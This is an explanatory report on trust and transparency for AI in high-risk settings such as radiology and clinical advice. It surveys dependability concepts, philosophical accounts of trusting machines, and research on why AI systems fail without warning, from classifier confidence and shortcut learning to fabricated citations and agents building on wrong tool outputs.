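# Trust and transparency for AI in high-risk settings when failures are not reliably signalled

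## What counts as a failure that is not signalled?

Hospitals, transport companies and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) for work in which a mistake can injure people or deprive them of something they are owed. A program may read scans for signs of a tumour, steer a vehicle or pick out benefit claims for investigation. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, may draft the notes of a medical consultation. A wrong output from an AI system often looks exactly like a right one, so the person who receives it gets no warning and may learn of the mistake weeks later or never. Engineers, regulators and philosophers study what would make it reasonable to rely on such a system, but they use words such as "trust" and "transparency" in different ways.

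### The basic terms

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and safety as freedom from unacceptable risk (both definitions are reproduced in Fowler's *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*). A setting can therefore be high-risk even if mistakes are rare, provided the harm they cause is severe enough. AI policy extends the idea beyond physical harm. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes the European Union's legal category of high-risk AI as covering systems whose purpose makes them sensitive for safety or for people's rights.

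Reliability is how consistently a system performs as required. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary from two international standards bodies, ties it to a stated period and stated conditions, so a claim that a product is "99% reliable" is incomplete without them. Reliability is also different from safety. A train that halts at every doubtful signal is unreliable but quite safe. Fowler gives a less obvious example in reply to a British transport secretary, who had argued for self-driving cars because 85% of road accidents involve human error. Fowler argues that this figure leaves out the far larger number of accidents that drivers' skill prevented. A car that never made a human mistake could still kill more people if it lacked that skill.

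Relying on a system means acting on its output in the expectation that it will perform as before. Trust is an attitude of the person who relies, and many philosophers think it requires more than reliance, such as an expectation of goodwill. Engineers tend to use a less demanding definition. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), for example, define trust as "accepted dependence" in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. Trustworthiness consists of the properties of a system, or of the people behind it, that justify trust in it. As Aleti, Hoda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers*, people trust some systems that do not merit it and distrust some that do.

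Official documents define "trustworthy" more broadly. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, lists seven characteristics, among them safety, security, privacy and fairness, and treats "valid and reliable" as necessary for the rest. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019, last revised in 2024) uses "trustworthy AI" as an umbrella term for five principles ranging from robustness to inclusive growth, so a technically faultless system could fall short of them. ISO/IEC has the shortest definition, which is the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. It leaves the expectations open but requires evidence that they are met, so good behaviour that nobody can demonstrate does not count. The evidence requirement is the more useful part of the definition for failures that are not signalled.

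NIST describes transparency as the extent to which people who deal with a system can get information about it and its outputs. It adds that a transparent system may still be inaccurate, though it is hard to establish whether an opaque one is accurate. Under the same heading, NIST asks how operators learn of an adverse outcome once it has been detected. That question applies only after detection, which is the step most in doubt when failures are not reliably signalled.

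### Fault, error and failure

Avižienis and colleagues distinguish between faults, errors and failures, which mean much the same thing in everyday speech. A failure is an event at the system's boundary in which the service that users receive departs from what the system is for. An error is a wrong state inside the system that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause, or supposed cause, of an error. Faults can lie dormant for a long time, and many errors never reach a user because the program overwrites the bad value or never uses it.

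Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes an incident that shows the whole chain from fault to error to failure. The system was a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs around several language models and sent the results to its owner by chat message. Because of a bug in the logging code (the fault), data saved for later use contained the text of an error page instead of industry news (the error). A language model read that text and produced an analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though no crisis had occurred. The assistant sent the analysis to its owner as a routine digest (the failure), and every automated test still passed. Wu calls this behaviour "fail-plausible", meaning that an internal error comes out as fluent text that fits the context but is false. Wu also argues that the model did what its training had prepared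 it to do with the text it received. For the model, the logging component's failure was an external fault, which matches how Avižienis and colleagues expect failures to spread from one component of a system to another.

Whether a system has failed can be a matter of judgement. Avižienis and colleagues define failure by what the system is for, not by its written specification, because the specification may be wrong or incomplete. In that case, people may recognise the failure only from its consequences. This is a bigger problem for AI than for a railway signal, because nobody has written down exactly what a good summary of a consultation contains, and two competent doctors can disagree about whether an omission makes a summary wrong.

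Some systems include a mechanism that checks the service and warns the user when something is wrong. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure signalled if the warning comes and unsignalled if it doesn't. The checking mechanism can also go wrong, by raising a false alarm or by missing a real loss of function.

In AI, a silent failure is a wrong output or action that neither the system nor any monitor attached to it flags in time for someone to act. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in the infrastructure that runs language models, uses the term similarly, for requests that return the standard success code and pass every health check even though the content is wrong. In older engineering texts, the term means almost the opposite. Avižienis and colleagues reserve "silent failure" for a component that delivers no output at all, and a "fail-silent" system is one that, to an acceptable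 extent, fails only in this way, which is often desirable. For example, a fail-silent altimeter goes blank when it fails, while one that fails silently in the AI sense shows the wrong altitude.

A component that goes silent when it fails alerts people only if they expect output from it. In Wu's assistant, a quirk of a text-processing tool stopped a monitoring script for seven days. A fail-silent component should stop when it fails, but a stopped monitor looks much like one with nothing to report, since neither sends alarms.

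The words "in time" also need a definition, and satellite navigation has had one for decades. *Integrity* (2011), an entry in the European Space Agency's encyclopedia Navipedia, distinguishes accuracy from integrity, which is how far a user can trust the information and includes the system's ability to warn when nobody should use it. Civil aviation typically sets accuracy requirements for 95% of position errors, while integrity requirements concern the extreme tail, at levels between 99.999% and 99.9999999%. Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA, describes a required deadline for the warning, called the "time-to-alert".

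Suppose an approach to a runway tolerates a position error of up to 40 metres, called the alert limit. The receiver cannot measure its true error in flight, so it computes a protection level, a bound that the true error should exceed only with a tiny, agreed probability. If the protection level rises above 40 metres, the system signals that it is unavailable. If the protection level is 30 metres but the true error is 45, the pilot has "hazardously misleading information". Engineers count this as an integrity failure if no alarm follows within the allowed time-to-alert.

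AI has no settled counterpart to this. ISO/IEC lists "integrity" among the characteristics of trustworthiness, but there it means unaltered data, or accuracy and completeness. A NIST glossary includes the navigation sense alongside several such meanings from computer security. The concept itself is also hard to apply to AI, because a protection level depends on assumptions about how position errors normally behave, and it is not clear what unit would be used to measure error in a program that writes prose.

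### Signalled, noticed, recorded

A system may signal its failure, a user may notice it, and an institution may record it. Any of these can happen without the others, though discussions of AI safety often treat them as one event.

A system can signal a failure without anyone noticing. One component of Wu's assistant could not find a file it needed and fell back to a mode without filtering. It logged the change, but nobody read the log entry for five days. Wu counts this as a silent failure because the warning never reached a person in a form they could act on. That criterion seems right, since otherwise any logged failure would count as signalled, even if nobody opened the log.

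Users also notice failures that nothing has signalled. Wu studied 22 incidents over eight weeks and found that people discovered roughly 70% of the silent failures by looking at the output. The system's 4,286 unit tests, which check pieces of a program one at a time, found almost none. The failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days before anyone discovered them. These figures come from one system whose operators classified their own incidents, and Wu chose only incidents with a silent phase. The study necessarily leaves out failures that nobody has noticed yet, so the 70% does not give a user's chance of spotting the next one.

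In medicine, there is a longer gap between a wrong output and harm to a patient, and people can intervene during it. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) reports on a language model that advised clinicians in 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics. Reviewers later judged its advice actively harmful in 115 of 1,469 encounters (7.8%). The harmful recommendation appeared in the final notes in 67 of those encounters. It did not appear in the other 48, but we cannot tell from the count alone whether the clinician saw the danger or passed over the advice for some other reason. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days, and its investigators attributed no serious adverse events to the system. Harmful outputs, their adoption by clinicians and injuries to patients therefore need to be counted separately.

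Records are the weakest of the three. The best figures cover hospital care in general, not AI. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), checked whether hospitals had recorded harm events that the inspector general's reviewers had already identified among patients in Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. The check covered 266 events at 154 hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. Hospitals had failed to record 49% of the events, and the inspectors could not tell whether they had recorded another 16%. Staff had often seen what happened but filed nothing. They did not regard 46% of the missing events as harm, and for 18% recording the event was not the hospital's practice.

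Hospitals reported even fewer events to outside bodies. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that, of 94 events hospitals had captured, 15 fell under a federal or state duty to report, and the hospitals reported five. If visible injuries to patients go unreported at this rate, wrong AI outputs that nobody noticed are unlikely to be recorded more reliably. *FailureAtlas* argues that silent software failures are scarce in issue trackers and incident reviews because most organisations have no means of noticing them. Its own catalogue contains only two, which is consistent with this argument but would also be expected if such failures were rare. A short list of recorded failures is therefore poor evidence of a low failure rate.

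### Two systems compared

An invented example shows how much signalling can matter. Two systems, A and B, each decide which of 10,000 X-rays need a doctor's attention. A makes more errors than B but flags cases as doubtful, while B flags nothing. Staff check every flagged case, correct every error among them and leave the right answers alone.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 10,000 cases | 200 | 100 |
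| Accuracy | 98% | 99% |
| Errors flagged | 180 | 0 |
| Correct cases flagged | 300 | 0 |
| Cases that staff check | 480 | 0 |
| Errors that pass | 20 | 100 |

B is the more accurate system, but it lets through five times as many errors. If every error that gets through does the same damage, B does five times the harm, yet an accuracy score would rank it higher.

Safety engineers use "diagnostic coverage" to mean the fraction of dangerous failures that automatic tests detect. The entry *diagnostic coverage* in Schneider Electric's product documentation takes this measure from IEC 61508, where it applies to hardware. The number of undetected dangerous failures is the total number of dangerous failures multiplied by one minus the coverage. For A, the coverage is 180 out of 200, or 90%, so 20 failures go undetected. For B, it is zero, so all 100 go undetected.

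A's advantage depends on how many of the flagged errors staff correct. If they correct a share *k*, A lets through 200 − 180*k* errors, which equals B's 100 when *k* is 5/9, or about 56%. Below that share, B lets through fewer errors. Staff may also grow careless, because 300 of the 480 flags are false alarms. The ranking could also reverse if the 20 errors that A does not flag were on average more than five times as harmful as B's.

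If the hospital gave B the same amount of checking, staff would have to pick 480 cases at random because they would have no flags to guide them. They would find about five errors and miss 95. To leave only 20 errors, they would need to check 8,000 of the 10,000 X-rays, and the system would then be of little use to the hospital.

A doctor reading an unflagged answer from A faces about a 1 in 476 chance that it is wrong. For an answer from B, the chance is 1 in 100. We know these odds only because the example stipulates the number of errors. A hospital that bought B would have to measure its errors itself, and B's outputs would not show which answers to check. What evidence could justify relying on B?

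## Can a machine be trusted, or only relied on?

A doctor who acts on the answers of system B, which flags nothing, relies on it. Philosophers disagree about whether the doctor can also trust it. The dispute is partly about what "trust" means, but it also concerns responsibility, because people who trust someone usually think that person owes them something. If a machine cannot owe anybody anything, any obligation to the doctor must fall on someone else, if it exists at all.

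An invented case helps to compare the answers. For three years, a hospital has used a program to sort chest scans into "clear" and "suspicious". A radiologist reads the suspicious scans, and patients with clear scans go home. Nobody has traced a missed tumour to the program. But the program doesn't indicate how uncertain its labels are, and nobody follows up the patients it clears. A missed tumour would probably be found years later at another clinic, where no one would check the old scan.

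### Reliance plus something more

People rely on ticket sellers, microwave ovens and tides. Ferrario (2026) points out in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that people can do this without noticing and without any belief about whether the thing will work.

Trust seems to differ from reliance. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) illustrates the difference with two cases. In the first, a burglar has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday and plans a break-in around her routine. In the second, a man with a chronic illness visits the doctor who has treated him for 15 years, confident that she can ease his pain. Both men rely on another person, but only the patient trusts that person.

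The philosopher Katherine Hawley described the standard view of trust as reliance "plus some extra factor". For Annette Baier, that factor is the other person's goodwill, as distinct from their dependable habits. Karen Jones adds an expectation that the other person will be moved to act by the thought that someone is counting on them. Russell Hardin's version is "encapsulated interest", which means that I trust you if I believe you take my interests into account because they are mine. He would not trust a "fully programmed automaton", even one built to discover and serve his interests, though he might rely on it heavily. According to Durán and Pozzi's (2025) survey, *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, Hawley's own choice for the factor is commitment. Commitment requires less warmth than goodwill, since a doctor who dislikes a patient can still honour a commitment to treat them well.

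Philosophers often test for the extra factor by asking what reaction to a failure would be fitting. Someone whose friend reveals a secret can reasonably feel betrayed and expect an apology, while someone whose car does not start can be disappointed, but it would be odd for them to expect an apology. The test also works for undiscovered failures, because passing on a friend's secret is a betrayal even if nobody finds out.

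None of these definitions fits every case. Richard Holton pointed out, for example, that a confidence trickster relies on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Ferrario concludes that the concept of trust is a poor basis for ruling out trust in machines, because it has no agreed definition even for trust between people.

### The case against trusting machines

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, breaks trust between people into five components. The person who trusts has confidence in the other, believes them competent, is vulnerable to what they do, could be betrayed by them, and credits them with a motive, which may be goodwill or a sense of obligation. Ryan accepts that AI can meet the first three conditions but argues that it fails the last two, because it has no emotions and nobody can hold it responsible. Some theorists drop those two conditions and treat trust as a calculation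 about how the other party will behave. Ryan considers this reliance rather than trust.

Hatherley reaches the same conclusion about medicine, comparing confidence in an AI system to confidence that the sun will rise. If a program's mistake leads to an avoidable death, people look for someone to blame among the designers, the supervising doctor and the hospital, and it would be misguided to blame the program. Hatherley also argues that if programs become better than doctors at diagnosis, doctors will be obliged to defer to them, and patients will depend on a program for judgements they used to trust a doctor to make. Patients could therefore lose a valuable relationship even if their diagnoses improve.

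Sceptics object partly to official language. In 2019 the European Commission's expert group on AI applied the word "trustworthy" to the technology itself as well as to the people and organisations around it. Hatherley calls this a conceptual misunderstanding and notes that Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, has suggested much the same. *I don’t think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, a study of rare-disease diagnosis, endorses Metzinger's concern that calling technology trustworthy is a category mistake. On the practical side, Joanna Bryson, whose argument Durán and Pozzi summarise, expects some developers to escape liability by blaming the supposed autonomy of their software.

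In the case of the scans, the sceptics would say that the program owes the patients nothing, though its designers and the hospital may owe them a great deal. This seems right, but the sceptics' proposals for replacing the word "trust" are less helpful. Ryan would change "trustworthy AI" to "reliable AI", but nobody at the hospital has checked whether the program is reliable. The review *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* reports a suggestion that doctors should instead have "confidence", a belief that what has happened before will happen again, but nobody at this hospital knows how the program has performed in the past.

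Most defenders of trust in AI deny that it must resemble trust in people. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020), in *Trust does not need to be human*, reply to Hatherley that trust in medical AI makes sense once we stop assuming that trust must be a relation between humans. A few philosophers accept the comparison with people and argue that machines have a little agency. One example is the Berlin key, which its owner cannot take out of the lock without locking the door. Because the key helps to make residents lock up, Starke and colleagues count it as an agent in a weak sense, and they say the same of AI. Durán and Pozzi doubt that such minimal agency can support responsibility. Their doubt seems right, since a resident could not reasonably blame a Berlin key for breaking.

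### Trusting the people behind the machine

Another option is to keep the moral side of trust but direct it at people. Margit Sutrop argues that talk of trust in AI is really about trust in the people and institutions that develop, deploy and use it. This view passes the betrayal test, because a patient whose tumour the program missed could reasonably feel betrayed by a hospital that had never looked for misses. On Sutrop's account, the developers and the hospital have a moral duty to make sure the program meets people's expectations, and the radiologist's trust is warranted if both deserve it.

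Trustworthy developers can still supply a bad program. Durán and Pozzi object that developers cannot always foresee the behaviour of a system that learns. Honest and careful developers may have no idea that their program misses tumours, and a radiologist who rightly trusts them would then be wrong to rely on it. Trust in the developers supports reliance on the program only if the developers have some way of finding out about its mistakes.

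Philip Nickel gives the machine a larger role. In his view, a doctor trusts a system by giving it "discretionary authority", a limited power to settle some question, while expecting both that it will work and that it ought to. The obligation concerns the system but falls on its designers and developers, whom the doctor trusts through the system. Durán and Pozzi wonder whether this is just trust in the developers again. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* reports that an international expert panel nevertheless defined trust in a similar, minimal way, as giving an AI system discretionary power over a specific health care task. The panel also agreed that only warranted trust should be promoted.

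Nickel's account is useful for the hospital because handing over authority is something a person does. Someone decided that no radiologist would read the clear scans, and patients can ask what evidence that person had. If the only evidence was three years without a reported failure, the trust was at best right by luck. The hospital can also hand over less authority, for example by letting the program decide the order in which a radiologist reads the scans but not whether a patient can go home.

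The computer scientist Alon Jacovi and colleagues define trust in AI as the expectation that a system will keep a stated contract. A contract for the scan program might require it to find 95% of tumours above a certain size on images from one type of scanner. The supplier would then owe the hospital that level of performance. A written contract would also show whether the program was required to flag scans it could not read. But a program that found only 80% of the tumours could produce the same three quiet years, so the radiologist's trust is warranted only if somebody has tested the program against the contract. Even then, the contract may leave out something that matters to patients.

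### Relying without checking

Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2019), in *In AI We Trust Incrementally*, define trust without mentioning goodwill or obligation. "Simple trust" is a willingness to rely on something without gathering further information about it. Something is trustworthy if it has properties that are objective reasons to rely on it in this way, and "reflective trust" is the belief that it does. A person who has both simple and reflective trust has "paradigmatic trust". Applied to radiologists who use the scan program, the definitions give four possibilities:

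| | Believes the program is trustworthy | Does not believe this |
|---|---|---|
| Relies without checking | Has studied the test results and now follows the labels (paradigmatic trust) | Follows the labels because the queue is long (simple trust only) |
| Keeps checking | Thinks highly of the program but still rereads every scan out of habit (reflective trust only) | Rereads every scan because of doubts about the program (no trust) |

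A good reason to value this kind of trust is that nobody can check everything. *Contextual Trust* (Kearns, 2022) gives the examples of driving without understanding the carburettor and wearing braces without knowing how the dentist reads X-rays. An AI system that needs constant checking may also save its users very little work.

Durán and Pozzi object that relying without checking is often just reliance. People cross bridges every day without inspecting them, and it is unclear what the word "trust" adds. Ferrario's more recent work avoids this objection by making trust a matter of degree. In his account, all reliance involves some trust, and the amount rises as people check less or become more confident. His example is a lung specialist who uses an AI system as successfully as his colleagues do, but reads the documentation and asks for second opinions each time. He relies on the system as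 appropriately as they do but trusts it less.

This account is the hardest to satisfy when failures are silent. Most things that people rely on without checking fail visibly. Passengers notice when a lift stops between floors, so they lose little information by not inspecting it. The scan program gives no sign when it misses something, so users who stop checking lose their only means of learning about its misses. Its record also looks better, because fewer checks find fewer mistakes.

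Ferrario, Loi and Viganò argue that a judgement of trustworthiness should weigh the benefits of success, the harm of failure and the cost of control, as well as the probability of success. Suppose a hospital uses a program to clear scans. A second reading of a cleared scan costs £20 and would catch any tumour, and the hospital values the harm of a missed tumour at £50,000. Skipping the second reading makes sense only if the program misses a tumour in fewer than one in 2,500 cleared scans. The hospital doesn't know whether the program meets this threshold, and second readings are one of the few ways to find out.

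Even if the program did meet it, the radiologist's trust might not be warranted. For Ferrario and Loi (2022), warranted trust requires more than a true belief that a medical AI system is trustworthy. The belief must be justified, perhaps through computational reliabilism, which assesses how people built and tested a system instead of its inner workings. The belief must also depend on the system's actual trustworthiness, so that it would change if the system did. If an update made the scan program miss twice as many tumours, the radiologist would see the same labels and the same clean record, and would still believe that the program was good. The radiologist's trust is therefore a matter of luck, even if the program is excellent.

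A research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute similarly finds that, for medical AI in general, there is no real justification for giving up monitoring, except perhaps in some very simple uses. It argues that explanations of a system's outputs do not change this.

A separate team could do the checking for the radiologist by following up a sample of the patients whom the program cleared and reporting any tumours the program had missed. The radiologist could then follow the labels without checking them, and would be told if the program got worse. The hospital would still be monitoring the program, so in Ferrario's terms it would trust the program less than the radiologist did. This account does not by itself settle who must pay for such a team. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò do not think that current AI can have moral obligations, but they accept that its developers may have some towards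 the people who trust it.

### When distrust is reasonable

If trust in the program would be right only by luck, some distrust seems the better attitude. In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) defend a careful or negative stance towards particular uses of AI, a stance they describe as partly rational and partly emotional. One example is a program that predicts illness for a health insurer. Even if independent agencies have certified the program, a customer has reason to distrust it, because the insurer earns more when the program overestimates the risk. The customer distrusts how the insurer uses the program, so better engineering would not remove the distrust.

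Distrust of this kind can exist alongside trust. Someone who understands a system well may trust it on the tasks its developers trained it for and distrust it elsewhere. Paaßen and colleagues also cite psychological experiments in which distrustful people did better than trusting ones in unusual situations, where routine strategies were less useful. They suggest that people who oversee AI may need some distrust, because they have to expect failures before they can intervene. But distrustful people also reject correct information, and an institution may make too little use of a good system.

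Distrust also has to rest on something the person does trust. Paaßen and colleagues give the example of a doctor who doubts an AI diagnosis because it conflicts with the doctor's own experience. In the scan case, the radiologist has the experience but never sees the scans the program clears, so cannot use it to catch the program's misses. General suspicion does not help much either, because it gives no reason to reread one cleared scan before another.

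The patients are in a worse position. Paaßen and colleagues use the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between a risk, which follows from one's own decision, and a danger, which comes from outside. The hospital took a risk when it adopted the program, but for the patients it is a danger because they did not choose it. They may not even know it exists, and a patient who distrusted it could do little except ask for a human reading. Paaßen and colleagues accept that individual distrust is a limited remedy and that institutions or regulators often need to act instead.

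### Matching trust to capability

Engineers usually focus less on whether trust is the right word than on how much of it people should have. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (Benk, Kerstan and colleagues, 2023) cites John Lee and Katrina See's influential 2004 paper on trust in automation for the idea that users' trust should match what a system can do. People accept a system's mistakes when they trust it too much and ignore its good advice when they trust it too little. Lee and See also distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour, because people who trust a system do not always rely on it.

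This is sensible advice, but the radiologist needs to know how capable the program is to follow it. Matching trust to each answer is usually impossible because, as Ferrario points out, the correct answer is typically unavailable when someone has to make the decision. Otherwise, nobody would need the AI system. A user may also just happen to accept the right answers and reject the wrong ones.

A clean record is weak evidence that the program rarely misses tumours. Suppose it has cleared 30,000 scans, and each missed tumour has a 2% chance of being traced back to it. If it had missed 30 tumours, there would still be a 55% chance that none had been traced (0.98 multiplied by itself 30 times). Someone who initially thought 30 misses and no misses equally likely should therefore be only about 65% confident that there were none. Thirty misses in 30,000 scans is one in 1,000, which is two and a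 half times the highest miss rate at which it made sense to skip the second reading.

A radiologist can match their trust in the program to its miss rate, if someone has measured that rate in similar patients by finding out later which of the cleared patients had tumours. The rate would describe a group of past patients, so the radiologist could not use it to identify which of today's scans is wrong. How long it would stay accurate depends on why the program misses tumours.

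## Why do AI systems fail without warning?

A rare tumour, a new scanner or a damaged file could each lead the hospital's scan program to wrongly label a scan "clear", and the label would look the same in each case. Researchers have described at least five sources of such failures: the labels a program can choose from, its training data, the way language models write, the ordinary software around a model, and the long chains of steps that some AI systems carry out.

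### A classifier has to pick a label

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. The scan program has two, "clear" and "suspicious". A typical classifier computes a raw score for each label and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. With raw scores *a* and *b*, the first label's share is e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*). If "clear" scores 5 and "suspicious" scores 1, the program reports 98% confidence in "clear". Scores of −3 and −7 also give 98%, because the percentage depends only on the gap between them. Low scores for both labels might mean that the scan resembles nothing in the training data, but the percentage doesn't show whether the scores were low. Given a photograph of a cat, the program would still answer "clear" or "suspicious", possibly with high confidence.

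In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built to combine several detectors of AI-generated images. Each detector scores an image from 0 (certainly a real photograph) to 1 (certainly AI-generated). In an extreme case, they gave the system a single-pixel image, and one detector returned 0.019, which amounts to 98% confidence that the image was real. A single pixel contains no useful evidence either way, but the detector had no option other than real or AI-generated.

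A classifier may assign unfamiliar inputs to one label more often than to others. Singh and colleagues cite earlier research in which detectors trained to separate real images from fakes labelled anything unfamiliar "real" by default, including images from new generators. This is probably because the detectors check for traces of the generators they know and label an image "real" when they find none. Similarly, a scan program that had learned the signs of common tumours might label a scan showing a rare one "clear". This would be worse than a false alarm, because no radiologist reads the clear scans.

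### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A classifier learns whatever patterns separate the labels in its training data, even patterns that have nothing to do with the task. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Test data from the same source usually contain the same shortcut, so the classifier passes its tests.

Singh and colleagues found a possible shortcut in their own test set of 2,000 face images, half of them AI-generated. Their best detector had an AUC of 0.996, meaning that a randomly chosen AI-generated image had a 99.6% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. A reviewer's question then led them to examine how the files had been compressed. In the 250 images of each kind that they checked, all the real photographs shared one JPEG setting and all the AI-generated images shared another, so a program could have sorted them using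 the file headers alone. On a second test set of 80 screenshots without this difference, the same detector had an AUC of 0.456 (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.59).

This does not prove that the detector relied on compression. Its training images also came from a type of generator closely related to the one that made the faces, which alone could explain the high score. To separate the two explanations, Singh and colleagues would have to recompress all the faces in the same way and repeat the test, which they have not done. Whatever the reason, the score of 0.996 was a poor predictor of the detector's performance on other images.

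An average can hide a similar problem inside one hospital. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 X-rays of collapsed lungs, and 900 of them show a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. A program that has partly learned to look for the tube finds 97% of the collapsed lungs with a drain but only 50% of those without one. Its overall detection rate is 923 in 1,000, or 92%, which looks good, but it misses half of the patients who have not yet been treated. Separate results for X-rays with and without drains would expose the problem, but only if someone thought to compare those groups.

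### Fluent text without grounds

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word or word fragment, and it does so in the same way whether its training data contained the relevant fact or only similar text. Legal citations have such a regular form that a model can easily produce a convincing one for a case that never existed. Training can also reward a guess over an answer of "I don't know".

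In 2023, a New York lawyer filed a brief citing six non-existent cases that ChatGPT had supplied. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, argues that the lawyer's review missed them because it could not distinguish real case names from invented ones. Rereading the brief more carefully would not have helped much, because the lawyer needed to look the cases up in a separate source.

A model can also build an explanation on a wrong guess. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about research papers. When an expert asked about "BVI noise" (blade vortex interaction, a source of helicopter noise), the system took "BVI" to mean "boundary value problem" and gave a consistent account of the wrong physics, which a non-expert might well have believed. The experts in the study rarely caught invented citation details, and one did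 so only because the mistake was in the expert's own name.

Qualified people find many such errors when they look for them. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, journalists in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers about the news from four AI assistants. They found major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, in 20% of the answers. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked only 50 conversations and found errors in nine of the 12 answers that made factual claims. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book by a real author. In two cases, the user preferred the answer with the most mistakes.

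### When users do not object

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, studied how often users show any reaction to a failure. Their data came from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote. After removing immediate refusals and conversations tagged as adversarial or explicit, Potts and Sudhof drew a random sample of 100,000 English conversations.

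Three language models first tagged each turn of the conversations for signals such as a factual error by the AI or frustration from the user. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then read a short report of the tags, but not the conversation itself, and decided whether something had gone wrong and whether the user had reacted. In a trial on 10,000 conversations, Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of these decisions. This agreement shows that the procedure is consistent, but the decisions could still be wrong because both models worked from the same tags. The tagging models agreed only moderately, after allowing for chance, on whether an answer contained a factual error.

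Opus 4.6 found a failure in 62,557 conversations. Potts and Sudhof classify 79% of these as invisible, 12% as visible and 9% as mixed. In the mixed conversations, the user reacted to some problems but not others.

"Invisible" here means only that the user showed no sign of a problem. Some users may have seen the mistake and closed the window. In the most common pattern, which Potts and Sudhof call "the walkaway", the conversation stops before the user has got what they wanted. An invisible failure is also not always silent, since a user could ignore an answer that came with a clear warning.

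In 63% of the conversations, the user made one request and got one answer, so they had no later turn in which to complain. In conversations with more than one turn, 50% of failures were invisible. This is the better estimate of how often users don't object to a failure when they have the chance, though people can also leave longer conversations without comment.

The share of failures that are invisible also depends on who is using the system. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) applied similar methods to about 27,000 conversations up to July 2025 and compared users by their skill with AI. The least skilled users met a failure in 24% of their conversations, and 86% of those failures were invisible. The most skilled met one in 64%, but only 22% of those were invisible. Invisible failures therefore occurred in about 21% of all conversations for the least skilled users and 14%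 for the most skilled, which is a smaller gap. Skilled users also attempted harder tasks. The comparison is partly circular, because the annotating model judged skill partly by whether users questioned and refined the answers, which is also what makes a failure visible.

### Failures stored as normal values

The ordinary software that connects a model to its inputs and users can make a failure look like a result. In an early version of Singh and colleagues' system, a detector that could not read an image returned 0.0. On their scale this means "confidently real", so a damaged file counted as a strong vote that the image was genuine. Similarly, if the hospital's software recorded a loading error as a tumour probability of zero, a damaged scan would be labelled "clear".

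Singh and colleagues changed the code so that a failed detector left a blank, but the program that combines the scores had not been trained to handle blanks. When they gave it only blanks, it returned 0.9995, which indicates near-certainty that the image was AI-generated. On the single-pixel image, four of the five scores were blank and the fifth was 0.019, yet the combined score was 0.9985, which contradicted the only working detector. The system did attach a warning that some detectors had failed. It would have avoided the wrong answer with a simple rule of giving no verdict unless at least two different types of detector had worked.

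No detector failed on any of the 2,080 images in the two test sets, so ordinary accuracy tests could not have revealed either problem. Singh and colleagues list 11 hidden defects in their system, and in nine of them the software represented a failure as a normal value. They make no claim about how common such defects are in other systems.

Wu's record of failures in a personal assistant contains similar cases. For months, 67 automated checks ran no code because their instructions were in a field that the checking program did not read. Each one counted as a pass. In another incident, a backup failed for 60 days because the operating system was blocking both the backup and the tools meant to find the cause. The tools returned empty results, which the diagnostic software recorded as normal.

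Software without AI can also fail without warning. Bajaj's examples include Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, which produced false shortfalls that looked like ordinary entries in local branches' accounts. As a result, more than 700 people who ran branches were wrongly prosecuted.

### Errors that agents build on

An agent is a system in which a language model uses tools, such as a file system or a booking service, to carry out a task over many steps. Later steps use the results of earlier ones, so one wrong value can spoil the rest of the task.

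*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested how agents react when tools fail partway through a task, using 24 tasks and six models. When the tool returned an explicit error, the agents treated it as a problem in 91.3% of trials. When it returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number that was off by 20% to 60%, they did so in 58.8%. That figure overstates how often they reacted to the wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which Kraishan had changed nothing. Some of those reports were responses to errors the tools produced on their own. Compared with that baseline, explicit errors raised the rate by 64.5 percentage points and wrong values by only 32. Instructing the agents to check each result made no difference.

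A simple calculation suggests why long tasks are risky. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong and the errors are independent, an agent completes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats this as a useful baseline that experiments have not confirmed.

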